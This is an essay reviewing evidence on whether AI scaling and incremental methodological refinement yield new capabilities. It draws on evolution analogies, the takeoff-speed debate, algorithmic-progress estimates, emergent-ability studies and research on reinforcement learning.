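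Researchers also disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, which is used for planning, grew more than the rest of the cortex. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives old figures in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but 17% of the chimpanzee's. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* finds only 7.6% of human cortical neurons in the prefrontal region, close to the 8% in comparable areas of the mouse. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the first paper compares amounts of cortex, the second compares numbers of neurons, and the two draw the region's boundary differently. Together they leave it unclear whether human planning needed a change in the brain's proportions.

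In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli objected on the basis of behaviour, arguing that the minds of humans and other animals differ in kind. Other animals can notice that two things look alike, but the three psychologists held that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, we see that a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin, though the two pairs look nothing alike. They argued that this gap affects nearly every area of thought, and that language or culture alone could not explain it.

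Even if they were right about the gap, that would not show that evolution had to replace the primate design. They accepted that the biology was continuous, and a gradual change in the brain could still cross a threshold in what the brain can represent. But their argument does make it risky to assume that more neurons are the whole explanation.

### What one generation leaves to the next

A third view is that human capabilities owe much to language and accumulated culture. People with brains about the size of ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote. By the estimates above, Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, but they built no cities. Calculus built on algebra inherited from earlier mathematicians and did not require larger brains.

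A simple model shows how a small biological change could have had a large effect. Suppose each generation works out one unit of knowledge for itself and keeps a fraction r of what the previous generation knew. The stock of knowledge settles at 1/(1 − r) units, which is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9, and 100 if r is 0.99. Slightly better memory, imitation or speech might raise r from 0.9 to 0.99, and the species would eventually know ten times as much.

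On this view, enlargement mattered partly because it made people better at learning from each other, so brain size is a poor guide to how much a larger network would gain on its own. Language models are unusual because they train on accumulated culture from the start.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has long argued that AI might improve abruptly because the step from chimpanzees to humans was short. One of his essays on the subject, "Surprised by Brains", appears in a book of debates by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the general argument. Our ancestors were once about as capable as chimpanzees, but in a geologically short time their descendants developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. A modest further improvement in AI might similarly turn a system of little use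 into an enormously powerful one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving descendants in their own environment, not for being good at science, technology or culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at science, but selection would have done little to favor those changes. AI developers aim for useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes early and improvement should be more continuous. Ngo (2020) named this the changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

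The reply depends on how well developers target the capabilities they want. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* says that simple improvements to chimpanzees probably existed, and that the question is whether people would overlook the equivalents in AI. They might overlook them if they relied on a measure like average loss on text, which gives rare skills little weight, much as a talent for chemistry would matter little to an animal living in a forest.

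Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how sudden the change would be. Their agreement matters more to whether refinement can lead to new abilities, because both allow that fairly small changes to an ape were enough.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump in abilities is not evidence that training will create something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training can add them. Pope attributes the human jump to a cause peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection then changes the genes only slightly. Culture removed this huge bottleneck by letting people pass on what they had learned. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because what a network learns stays in its parameters from one step to the next.

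This is a good explanation of why human progress sped up, but it overstates how much learning was lost between generations before then. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, mention crows that pass on patterns of tool use. If other animals have some culture too, the existence of culture alone can't explain why only human progress sped up. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that explaining one historical jump does not make the whole of evolution irrelevant to AI.

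### Is the genome a trained model or a program?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, thinks people usually match the wrong parts when they compare evolution to the creation of AGI. The analogy he rejects in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) has three ingredients. First, an automated search, such as gradient descent, finds an inner algorithm. Second, the search does most of the design, so people don't understand what it has found. Third, the algorithm is an AGI by itself, with no further help from the search. Byrnes finds any two of these plausible together, but not all three.

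He prefers to compare the genome to source code.

| In biology | In AI |
|---|---|
| The human genome | The code for building and training a network |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained network's behaviour |

Evolution isn't in the table because the engineers who write the code take its place. One reason for this mapping is that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections. The genome has no room for most of what an adult knows, so it must mainly specify a way to learn. (Byrnes later conceded that the number of connections is a poor measure of stored information, but he thinks the conclusion survives very cautious assumptions.)

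He also argues that an automated search would be too slow to invent such a learner from scratch. If each candidate has to learn for months before anyone can score it, the search gets only dozens of bits of information, which is enough to adjust a few settings in a design that people already understand. Repeating evolution on computers would be far harder. Shulman and Bostrom put the world's animals at about 10^25 neurons. At 1,000 operations a second for each, simulating a billion years in one year would take

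10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second

They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44, compared with 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of the time. They expect a well-designed search to need far less, but can't say how much less.

Commenters offered Byrnes a strong counterexample, GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from its prompt. Gradient descent had found this way of learning, so training had produced a learner, as evolution did. Byrnes replied that the learning was shallow, because the model could not build new ideas on top of each other without changing its parameters. His reply was more convincing in 2021 than it is today, because reasoning models now work through long problems in writing with their parameters fixed. They still don't keep what they learn as people do, so his reply remains partly right.

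The choice of mapping changes what we can conclude.

| Conclusion | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Training one fixed design can reach human abilities | Some support | No direct support |
| Small changes to a design can lead to new abilities | Supported | Supported |
| A larger copy of a good learner can gain new abilities | Supported, if size did most of the work | Supported, on the same condition |
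| Training can create a learner that nobody designed | Supported | No direct support |
| Today's networks are good enough learners to enlarge | No support | No support |

Byrnes's mapping supports scaling more than it first appears to. He treats the size of the neocortex as one of the brain's adjustable settings, like the size of a neural network. If the neuron counts are a fair guide, the last few million years of human evolution largely consisted of running similar code with a higher setting. But that code had already evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the comparison doesn't show that engineers have written anything as good.

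### Does the brain learn as deep networks do?

If the brain used gradient descent, that would be some evidence that engineers have the right kind of learner. *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 essay, considers whether the brain uses backpropagation, which passes an error back through a network to work out how much each connection contributed to it. If the brain does this, evolution and engineers have found the same solution. If backpropagation could have evolved but something better did instead, AI may need a new learning algorithm. If it could not have evolved, we learn little from the comparison.

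Neuroscientists have traditionally thought it implausible that the brain uses backpropagation, and the essay reports replies to three objections by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. The first objection is that nobody gives the brain correct answers, but it could learn by predicting its own input. The second is that neurons send brief pulses rather than precise numbers, but the rate of the pulses can represent a number. The third is that a neuron would have to signal both what it detects and its error. Hinton suggests that the change in the neuron's activity over time could signal the error.

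The hardest objection to the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation was that errors would have to travel back along connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, which the brain does not have. Hinton gave up on the idea for a decade because of this. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn well even if errors return through fixed, random connections.

These replies make it plausible that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but they are not evidence that ours does, and the question remains open. A commenter on the essay adds that whether the brain follows a gradient matters more than how it calculates one, since there are ways other than backpropagation. Another points out that the same learning rule works on many different architectures. So even if the brain does learn this way, its architecture could contain something that today's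 networks lack.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

Every version of the argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. Observers would find this however unlikely it was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and show that how much it matters depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them.

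Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of the set of all observers like us, and our existence favours neither hypothesis. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, also favours hypotheses on which more such observers exist. If we started by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, it would make easy evolution 10^1000 times more likely than hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no evidence. Philosophers have not settled which principle is right.

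Under the first principle, we can still learn from traits that our existence did not require. Suppose echolocation evolves either on every planet like ours or on 1% of them. We would exist whether or not bats echolocated, so finding that they do multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by 100. Intelligence in distant relatives is informative for the same reason. Octopuses learn and use tools, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively.

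These cases suggest that evolving a fairly clever animal is not extraordinarily hard once nervous systems exist. They don't show how hard nervous systems were to evolve, since all these animals inherited them. They also don't cover the step from the intelligence of a crow or elephant to that of a human, which as far as we know happened only once. Humans may have prevented a second case by taking over the world first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many of the ways it might have been hard.

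The selection effect guarantees that some path led to us, but not that its final stretch was simple. The neuron counts are slight evidence that it was. If human intelligence had needed many new inventions after the apes, we would expect the human brain to depart much further from the primate pattern. Even if few were needed, any one of them could still have been very unlikely.

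## Whether AI research moves by small steps or by replacement

Unlike evolution, AI researchers can borrow ideas from anywhere instead of only modifying the design they already have. In 2025 this difference led to a long argument in the comments under *A Bear Case*. One reader had suggested that steady improvements to language models might add up to AGI, just as small evolutionary changes added up to human intelligence. Thane Ruthenis, who wrote the essay, answered that small changes add up to something new in kind only when all the candidates share a "general-purpose substrate", which has to meet two conditions.

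1. Every candidate is a particular setting of the same underlying quantities.
2. A path of small changes connects any two candidates, and everything along the path is useful.

Ruthenis thought that small changes to a genome or a network's parameters can add up to qualitatively different capabilities, but that technology has nothing like them. Nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Transformers also didn't develop by small steps from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.

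The second condition is too strong even for Ruthenis's examples. No series of working animals seems to lead from the giraffe's laryngeal nerve to a direct one, and gradient descent finds no useful intermediate steps toward a ten-bit parity. Evolution and training have achieved a lot without meeting this condition, so technology may not need to meet it either.

### Many small gains

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, replied that progress doesn't require a continuous space of designs. It only requires many separate things to improve, with gains that accumulate. His example was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. At that point, 21 innovations had made training 15 times faster. The gains multiply, so the average innovation made training about 14% faster:

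15^(1/21) ≈ 1.14

The innovations affected almost every part of the system, including the attention mechanism, the precision of the arithmetic and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes further separate changes that cut the record by another 20% later in 2025, to 2 minutes 20 seconds. However, *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts the third record, which introduced an optimizer called Muon, as a breakthrough.

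The speedrun is good evidence that modest improvements can multiply into a large one. But the target loss is fixed, so the fastest run produces a model that predicts text no better than the slowest one. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that almost all the algorithmic gains in the contest are reductions in computation. These gains would lead to a new ability only if someone used the freed computation to train a larger model, and only if larger models gain new abilities.

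### Horses and cars

Ruthenis objected that Kwa's account seems to imply that people invented cars by breeding better horses, and refrigerators by improving cold cellars. We can trace the car back through a long series of small improvements, but for most of that history the best way to travel was by horse, and horses contributed nothing to the car's design. Similarly, Ruthenis expects AGI to come from research that is currently out of favour, not from tinkering with language models.

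Ruthenis then retracted the claim that technology has no continuous space of designs, and suggested that "the space of ideas the human mind is capable of conceiving" is essentially such a space. The original argument was that small steps in technology can't lead to a new kind of thing. The retraction leaves a weaker claim, that small steps can do this but usually start from somewhere other than the current best method.

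Kwa agreed that technologies from a different lineage often displace older ones, but doubted that well-funded technologies improve in sudden jumps. Cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, he wrote, and before good refrigerators there were poor ones that contaminated the ice with ammonia. Ruthenis replied that the argument had been about continuity in design, not performance. Performance may improve gradually even when the design changes abruptly, Ruthenis guessed, because a new approach usually starts out promising but bad. People work on prototypes, and the approach becomes commercially viable as soon as it is slightly better than the old one.

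In a hypothetical example, an old method gains 10 points a year and a new one gains 30, but the new one starts far behind.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| New method | 20 | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| Best available | 100 | 120 | 140 | 200 |

Plotted alone, the bottom row is a line that gets steeper after year 4 but never jumps, even though one technology completely replaced another. A smooth trend in AI performance is therefore weak evidence against critics like LeCun, who expect a different method to take over. The example also shows that a change of method need not cause a sudden leap.

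Kwa also pointed out that *A Bear Case* had allowed that the missing ingredient might be only a slight tweak to the architecture of language models. A tweak would belong to the same lineage, so the lesson of the horse and the car wouldn't apply to it.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The language models that preceded transformers also had scaling laws, so another reader was wrong to think the transformer settled the matter in Ruthenis's favour by being the first to have them. The leading models before transformers were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Hestness and colleagues published power laws for LSTM language models in December 2017, half a year after the transformer paper, but they didn't use transformers or cite that paper.

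The transformer was also less of a leap than it looks. Attention, which lets a network draw on any part of its input, had appeared about three years earlier and had already improved machine translation. Researchers first added it to recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. Attention became more important and eventually made recurrence unnecessary, so the transformer kept attention and removed recurrence. Kwa added that a graph of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) over time shows basically no jump when transformers arrive. The slope may change by a factor of less than two, but even that could be an artefact of a switch in how the errors were measured.

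Machine translation itself is a better example for Ruthenis's view. Until 2014 the best programs were complex systems designed largely by hand. Neural translation worked very differently and quickly overtook them, and decades of further work on hand-built systems would probably not have led to it. The commenter who raised this example expects something like it to happen again, but noted that the example was already ten years old and thought that many smaller innovations had driven progress since then.

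### How much came from a few large changes

Researchers have tried to measure how AI methods improve by tracking the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that won a major contest in 2012, has since fallen about threefold each year. They attribute such gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

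Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They found that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of progress at that rate, or a nearly eightfold saving. That is large for a single idea but small compared with the total saving over the period.

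Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho's estimate of that total as 22,000-fold but divide it very differently in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of computation and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. After allowing for this, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

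So the same history looks like many small steps or one big one, depending on the scale at which we compare the methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Splitting a network into expert modules might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers who test ideas in small runs could easily dismiss the change. In that case, small-scale tests are deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense, because the design that scores better in the test is further from what the researchers want.

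Even within one lineage, improvement came more from better data than from better designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In their largest runs, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, as we would expect if many gains appear only at larger scales.

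Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, since networks and computer clusters tend to break down in new ways as they grow. This makes refining a method hard to separate from scaling it, because doing the same thing with more computation itself required a series of design changes.

### OpenAI's loss curve

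In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at first, and then by about 17% a year.

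Under the scaling law for GPT-3, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before. A faster fall therefore needs faster growth in computation, better methods or better data, and the graph doesn't show which of these caused it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same points plotted against training computation, which would help to tell these causes apart.

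The dull explanation for the bend seems fairly plausible. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model released around that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that the company had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. OpenAI would then have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is better. If it is right, the bend is the reverse of the car example, because performance changed abruptly while the lineage stayed the same.

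Part of the bend may also come from the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. He also notes that the held-out sample is small, though he doubts that measurement problems produced the shape of the curve.

Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The models kept improving because OpenAI was changing what came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement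 learning. Pretraining loss cannot reflect such a gain, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with public parameters and base models that predict text equally well. The newer ones were still better, and the improvement was 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that the figure carries over to the leading companies' models.

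This supports Kwa's picture of progress from many sources, since one source can stop producing gains for years while another takes over. It also gives a rough test of his guess in the exchange that a big architectural innovation would probably make AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast afterwards, without a great leap. The test is rough because reasoning models were a change in training, not architecture, and the first of them appeared before he wrote. A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that the slope of a broad capability index roughly doubled around the time they arrived. It adds that the speed-up in 2024 was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. We might expect this pattern if each company sped up once, when it adopted the new kind of training at scale.

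The pattern isn't universal. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth. That measure tests models on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The 2026 change in trend also appears in only some measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, the loss data depart from their earlier trend, but two broader measures of capability don't. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

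### Lock-in

If better methods often come from other lineages, it matters whether anyone works on those lineages. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is the best one. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Their main components existed by the late 1980s, but the networks became practical only after researchers repurposed chips designed for video games. Transformers suit those chips much better than LSTMs do, because a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel and an LSTM processes them one at a time. Chipmakers now design hardware with transformers in mind, so a rival method also has to overcome a hardware disadvantage.

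Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, extends the worry to science as a whole. He treats each scientific framework f as a point in a landscape with a cost C(f), which combines what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with and how much it obscures. Science, he argues, improves its framework by small steps and has reached a point f_now where

slope of C at f_now ≈ 0, but C(f_now) > C(f*)

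Here f* is the best possible framework, so science would be at a local optimum. Mabrok blames habits of thought, established notation, wars, politics, and institutions that make it easier to publish and get funding within the dominant framework.

His best example is the theory of how wings produce lift. The standard theory, which he dates to 1910, applies only to wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague derived lift from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics and showed that the standard theory's key condition is a special case. The pioneers of flight could have used the same principle, but they used a different approach and later engineers followed them.

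Mabrok answers four objections.

- Science does have revolutions. He replies that they are too rare and too timid, since even quantum mechanics kept differential equations.
- Theories have to fit the data, which leaves few options. He replies that data constrain a theory's predictions but not its form. Newton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics make the same predictions, but only Lagrange's extends naturally to field theory.
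- The best framework might be too difficult for human minds. He replies that computers already let us use theories we couldn't handle unaided, and that the frameworks we can understand may include several local optima anyway.
- According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no search strategy is best on every landscape. He replies that the theorems cover arbitrary landscapes, while nature has regularities that a better strategy could exploit.

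The second and fourth replies seem right. The first is weaker, because calling revolutions "too rare" requires a standard for how many there should have been, and Mabrok doesn't have one. The model itself also has a problem, because a slope only makes sense if we can say which frameworks are near each other, and Mabrok gives no measure of distance. Ruthenis first pointed to a similar gap in technology.

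AI doesn't currently meet Mabrok's definition of a trap, because small changes still bring significant improvements, as the efficiency estimates and the recent fall in OpenAI's loss show. The current approach could still have a lower limit than some alternative, but the field hasn't reached that limit. Some researchers are also trying other approaches. LeCun is building world models, and Sutskever's company is reportedly working on a very different learning mechanism. Hooker's argument suggests that such rivals will start at a disadvantage, and a long period of poor results would not show that their ideas are bad.

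### AI systems as inventors of methods

AI systems could change the design search by carrying it out themselves. Mabrok sees a paradox in this, because a model trained on existing research should mostly produce variations on it and so seems unlikely to find a different lineage. He thinks a model could still find one, partly because the training data also contain abandoned ideas, and partly because a model has no career to protect or funding agency to please. But he warns that AI could deepen the trap if people use it mainly to speed up work within existing frameworks.

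However, a model can also get stuck on safe ideas, even without career incentives. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes language models that proposed changes to training methods and a system that ran each proposal and reported the result. An evolutionary search over these ideas cut the training time of a nanoGPT model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 within ten rounds, though the ideas tended to stop improving early. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train the model to propose better ideas, the average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably earned some reward.

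Newer models have gone further. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares several models in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments, and in every run they shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable added new ideas to a stronger starting solution, which the other two had been unable to do.

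Open-ended research is harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says current agents lack creativity and judgement, among other things, but that more targeted training might supply them. OpenAI's chief scientist is more optimistic. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

The speedruns provide limited evidence about replacement because they score a method by how well it performs within a fairly small budget. A new lineage typically starts out worse than the method it will replace, and its advantage may appear only at a much larger scale. An AI system that was good at finding such methods would have to spend a long time on candidates that performed worse than the existing method, and it would probably get a low score in these tests.

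## Whether more training has produced new kinds of ability

Speedruns measure how quickly researchers can reach an ability that models already have. Since 2022, researchers have also debated whether larger training runs produce abilities that smaller ones do not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of apparent examples. On a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some methods also helped only above a certain size. For example, asking a model to write out its steps improved its answers to maths word problems only above roughly 100 billion parameters.

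The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected the cause was its design, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, which showed that the task did not require a model that reads in both directions.

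The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

### Ten steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right. If errors are independent, the model's expected score is p^10.

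| Chance of getting one step right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps right | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

The middle row rises steadily, but the bottom row stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect because it can make a rare ability look absent. With 100 questions, a model at p = 0.5 would score exactly zero about nine times in ten.

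Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and with more test questions even the smaller models turned out to beat chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. (They concede that errors aren't really independent, but the simple formula reproduces the published curves fairly well.)

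This result gives little support to the view that refinement can't lead to new abilities, though people often cite it against bold claims about scaling. Someone who needs a ten-step calculation will almost never get a correct answer from a model at p = 0.5, while a model at p = 0.9 succeeds about a third of the time. The scoring rule explains why the change looked sudden, but the change is just as useful. If anything, the table shows how small, steady gains can add up to a large difference in what a model can do.

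### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer, so there are no per-step probabilities to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of these tasks with the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives each option, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same score to two large multiple-choice exams and found that the jump remained. Models improved only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whichever metric the researchers used.

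Chance differences between training runs can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that addition models trained from different random starts fall into two clusters, one that succeeds and one that fails, even on a continuous metric. If two runs in ten learn a skill at one size and nine in ten learn it at the next, a company that trains one model of each size would probably see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, although the larger size only made learning the skill more likely.

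Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism behind such jumps. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size.

In one task, the model had to continue a repeating sequence. This takes two kinds of attention head, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. One links each token to the token before it. The other, usually called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The probability the model gave the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, just as the heads formed these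 patterns. Because that probability is a continuous measure, the jump can't be a result of scoring answers as pass or fail.

Baherwani and colleagues then imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump on the version of the model from just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, so almost everything else it needed was already in place, as it was for the Avida programs just before they evolved EQU. The grokking networks formed new circuits under ordinary gradient training, so the claim that such training only strengthens existing mechanisms is false, at least for small models.

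Larger models learned these patterns earlier and more reliably. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten did at 160 million parameters and above. But other small models did learn it, so small models must have been able to express the mechanism. Extra parameters seem to have helped training find it.

The architecture mattered too. In one artificial task, a transformer had to produce output bits that were each the parity of three of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in abrupt steps as it found one set of three bits after another. It failed to learn when there were 32 input bits and each output depended on an intermediate number of them. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the original task almost at once. MLP-Mixer, a newer design without attention, was far better than the transformer at finding the correct pattern, although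 the researchers observed this on only one artificial task.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Many of the largest gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, then

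pass@1 = 2%, and pass@128 = 1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 92%

A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@128 can already produce the solution but seldom does.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat the base models they had started from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On a maths test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success, because when the researchers read the solutions to 25 problems that a base model rarely got right, they found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

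Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, whereas distillation can give them new ones.

Later studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts. In another run, however, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when formatting errors were ignored. This suggests that some real improvement in reasoning comes late in training.

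*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from and divided each gain into three parts. The first comes from finishing more answers within the token limit, and the second from getting more of the finished answers right. The third comes from problems that the trained model solved and the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse. This third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them.

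The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the ProRL project's objection that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and covered too few kinds of task. The objection is reasonable, but Yang's comparison included a later ProRL model, and when that model was held to its training limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing within the limit.

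### Problems just out of reach

The most common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward of zero and the model learns nothing. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore can't teach a solution the model never produces. Partial credit helps here, as it did when networks had the same trouble learning hidden parities.

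Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a programming language they had made up, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but the model soon stopped improving and still almost never wrote a fully correct program. Training succeeded when it started with this partial credit and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

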